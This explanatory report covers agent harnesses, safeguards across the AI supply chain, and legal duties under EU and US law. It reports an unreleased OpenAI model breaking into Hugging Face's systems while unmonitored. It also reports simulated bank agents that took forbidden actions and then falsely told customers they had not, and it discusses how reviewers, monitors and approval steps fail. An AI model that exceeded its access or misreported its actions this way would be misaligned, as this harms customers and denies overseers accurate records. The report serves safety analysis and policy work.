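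The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* listed better elicitation as an area of investment. It also treated any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model could do, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company was tightening its safeguards more widely because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyber abilities.

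A harness can also affect whether a safeguard applies. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of cyber risk, and critics accused the company of releasing it without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It said the model had not shown that ability (Fortune, 2026, reporting both positions). How long a model can work alone depends partly on its harness and budget, so under OpenAI's reading, a model could be exempt at release and meet the condition later without retraining.

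### The same model under a bank's rules

A bank that uses an AI agent needs to test how often the system it actually runs will break the rules, rather than what the model could do in the best possible harness. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) measured this in a simulated bank with a 40-section manual based largely on EU law. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in five harnesses. The simulation never blocked a forbidden action, so any payment an agent made went through. A program then scored each case from the record of the agent's actions and messages.

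| Harness | Cases with a violation | Correct cases, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow that runs the checks first | 7.4% | 88.5–93.6% |
| Agent that chooses its own tool calls | 9.6% | 84.6–92.3% |
| Same agent, but it must search for the rules | 11.5% | 82.1–89.7% |
| Same agent, with a long customer history | 11.1% | 85.9–91.7% |
| Same agent, with a reviewer | 6.4% | 89.7–93.6% |

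The figure for the fixed workflow is calculated from the study's totals. A case counted as correct if the agent broke no rule and did everything it should have done, so a system couldn't score well by refusing every request.

The harness mattered much more for some models than for others. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly with the reviewer and 82.1% when it had to search for the rules, while DeepSeek-V4.1-flash stayed within two points across all five harnesses. Of the four models, Qwen ranked first with the reviewer, by one case out of 156, and last with the search, by nine cases. The difference in harness effects between models fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Huyut also cites a study of six models in which the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety. Even with an average effect that small, the harness could have a large effect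 on the one model a bank uses.

The reviewer, another copy of the same model, checked each action and message before it went out. It removed a third of the violations without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests, though the system processed about 1.8 times as much text. It did not reduce one common error, miscounting the 14 days in which a customer may withdraw from a loan, probably because the reviewer miscounted in the same way as the agent. A few lines of ordinary code would count the days correctly, so a better harness could fix this.

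In about 26% of the violations, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the deadline, then said it couldn't cancel because the deadline had passed. Huyut used two language models to find these cases and checked a sample by hand. The rate is approximate, partly because the simulated customer's scripted reply assumed a refusal and may have prompted the denial. Even so, an inspector who read only the conversations would have marked these cases as correct.

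The study is limited because the bank was invented, the models were of moderate size, and Huyut had switched off their extended reasoning. Stronger models might make fewer mistakes with dates and depend less on the harness.

### Who can act, and what each can see

In Huyut's simulation, one program recorded every action, but in a real compound system several companies may each hold part of the record, and an inspector who wants all of it has to get each part from the company that holds it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an agreed set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The deploying organisation has less control in each successive situation.

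The table applies the same reasoning to misuse.

| Who | What they can see | Main measures | Cost to legitimate users | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text going into and out of its own model | Use policies, account checks, filters | Refusals and identity checks | Work done with other models |
| Router operator | Requests to several models | Combined logs, limits on where requests go | Less privacy | Users who connect to providers directly |
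| Harness developer | The whole run, if it hosts the harness | Logs, permissions, human approval | Interruptions | Harnesses on users' own computers |
| Tool host | Calls to its own tool | Account checks, restricted functions | Delay or exclusion | Tools that users can download |
| Supplier of materials | The order and the customer | Screening of orders and buyers | Delays and extra paperwork | Suppliers that don't screen |

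The model provider is best able to safeguard a system when the whole task runs on its model, because the harness sends it the tool results along with everything else. Anthropic's policy, for example, combines filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests with exemptions for trusted users. The exemptions matter because filters can block useful research. In ABLE, seven models refused every task, although a vaccine researcher could have good reason to request similar work. A university laboratory can probably prove its identity more easily than a new company or a student.

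Even an accurate filter produces many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will flag 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 530 is harmful. Blocking every flagged request would annoy many customers, and sending them all to human reviewers would require a large staff. Looking at an account's requests over several weeks would help, since someone pursuing a harmful project will usually make more than one suspicious request.

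Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI's newest monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, which also reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Monitoring customers' requests may cost much more or much less, but some providers will be tempted to save the money.

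A router operator can see patterns that no single provider can, such as one customer sending related pieces of a task to three different models. To notice them, the operator has to store each customer's requests together, which creates a valuable target for thieves and may breach confidentiality agreements. The operator also decides what happens after a refusal. If the router treats every refusal as a technical failure and tries the next model, refused requests will tend to end up with the provider that has the weakest safeguards.

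The harness developer can see the most if it runs the harness on its own servers. It sees the original task, every tool call and every result, so it can recognise a harmful project even when each step looks innocent. It can also limit what the agent may touch, or ask a person to approve risky actions, though people who get too many requests learn to click "yes" without reading them. If the harness is a free program that runs on the user's computer, its developer normally sees nothing, and the user can remove the approval step.

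A tool host sees less of the user's purpose, but it controls a step that may be essential to the agent's task. A company that runs an online protein-design tool could let anyone use its ordinary functions and reserve the most sensitive ones for verified researchers. This restriction has little effect if users can download an equally good tool, as they can in much of biology. Restrictions work better for services that are hard to copy, such as an automated laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers.

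Suppliers of physical materials come last in the chain, and their checks work no matter which model or harness helped plan the order. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A false alarm may delay an honest laboratory's order. Screening is far from complete, because some suppliers don't do it and software can't reliably recognise a danger that resembles nothing on its lists. Results from ABC-Bench suggest that language models could make such dangers harder to recognise. Governments control certain chemical ingredients, but many others have ordinary industrial uses.

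Open-weight models weaken most of these measures. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer, with a free harness and downloaded tools, leaves no record with a model provider, router operator, harness developer or tool host. In the earlier example of four independent checks, a user who controls three of them cuts the share of harmful tasks caught from 76% to 30%. For biological and chemical misuse, the remaining check is often the supplier of materials. Cyber misuse needs no such supplier, so the remaining check is usually the owner of the targeted network.

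Before release, developers of open-weight models can still test them in strong harnesses, leave some dangerous material out of the training data, or delay publication if the results are worrying. They can't recall the weights afterwards, so the safety buffer matters more for these models than for a model that stays on a company's servers.

### Who is responsible in law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats models and systems separately. A *general-purpose AI model* can perform many kinds of task and be built into many products. It becomes part of an *AI system* when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them and give information to the firms that build on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, its provider must also test it, reduce serious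 risks and report serious incidents.

When a company builds a system on someone else's model, its duties depend mainly on the system's purpose. The heaviest duties apply to uses listed as "high-risk". Huyut points out that the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not a bank's customer-service agent. The duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027. A general coding agent would not normally be high-risk, even if it could also carry out a cyberattack.

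In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a firm that modifies a model should become a model provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation, and the highest figure in their survey was about 10%. Writing a harness uses no training computation. So a firm could greatly increase what a model can do without reaching that threshold.

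The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, partly fills this gap on the model provider's side. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test models with tools and harnesses like those they expect people to use. They must also leave a safety margin for improvements made after the assessment, similar to what Davidson and colleagues had proposed. But a provider can't reliably predict what thousands of other firms will build.

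American state laws also focus on whoever trains the model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, counting any later fine-tuning they do themselves. Its most demanding duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, uses much the same definitions. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 instead used a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. SB 3444, a bill before Illinois lawmakers in 2026, also proposed to define a frontier model as one trained with more than $100 million of computation.

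Under each of these definitions, a company becomes a covered developer by training a very large model. A company that wraps another developer's model in a powerful harness, connects it to specialist tools and sells the result to millions of people is not covered, whatever its revenue.

That company must still follow other laws, including the rules of its industry, though even these can leave gaps. Huyut notes that when American bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026, they left generative and agentic AI outside its scope. In the EU, a new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product and can make both the maker of a finished product and the maker of a faulty component pay for injuries. The directive gives firms a reason to be careful, but it works best when a product fails an ordinary user, because a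 harness that does exactly what a criminal asks is much less clearly "defective".

### Should integrators and tool hosts have duties too?

The case for extending legal duties beyond model developers is that a developer can't test every combination other firms will build, and each of those firms knows its own combination best. If only model developers have duties, an integrator can connect a sensitive tool and treat any harm that follows as the developer's problem. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues argued that governance should cover later enhancements and the way people use models, as well as large training runs. Reid and colleagues add that some failures arise between organisations and can't be fixed by any one of them alone. They don't recommend particular laws, but such failures are a standard reason for public rules.

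The main argument for keeping duties on frontier developers is that only a few companies train models at this scale, while thousands integrate them into products. The developers have money and specialist staff, and a safeguard in a hosted model protects every product built on it from misuse. Most integrators make harmless products such as invoice readers. If compliance cost each company $200,000 a year, ten frontier developers would pay $2 million in total, while 5,000 integrators would pay $1 billion. Small firms would struggle the most, and some would leave the market to the model developers, which already compete with them by selling their own harnesses.

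Broad duties on harnesses would also miss the people who cause the most concern. A criminal won't register a private harness, and popular harnesses that suit a model usually perform about equally well, so controlling one product would achieve little while others remain uncontrolled. The case against legal duties is weaker for tool hosts and suppliers of materials. Fewer services carry out sensitive laboratory work or make DNA to order, and their checks also catch people who use open-weight models. An honest customer can usually explain an order. A legal duty would also stop careful suppliers from losing business to careless ones.

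Companies that host agents for other people fall between these cases. A duty to keep records of what the agents did and to investigate clear signs of serious harm would rely on information these companies already have. The threshold could depend on what an agent can do and how many people use it, so that the invoice reader stays exempt. The duty makes no sense for someone who only publishes a harness's code, because they have no user records to keep and could comply only if they stopped publishing.
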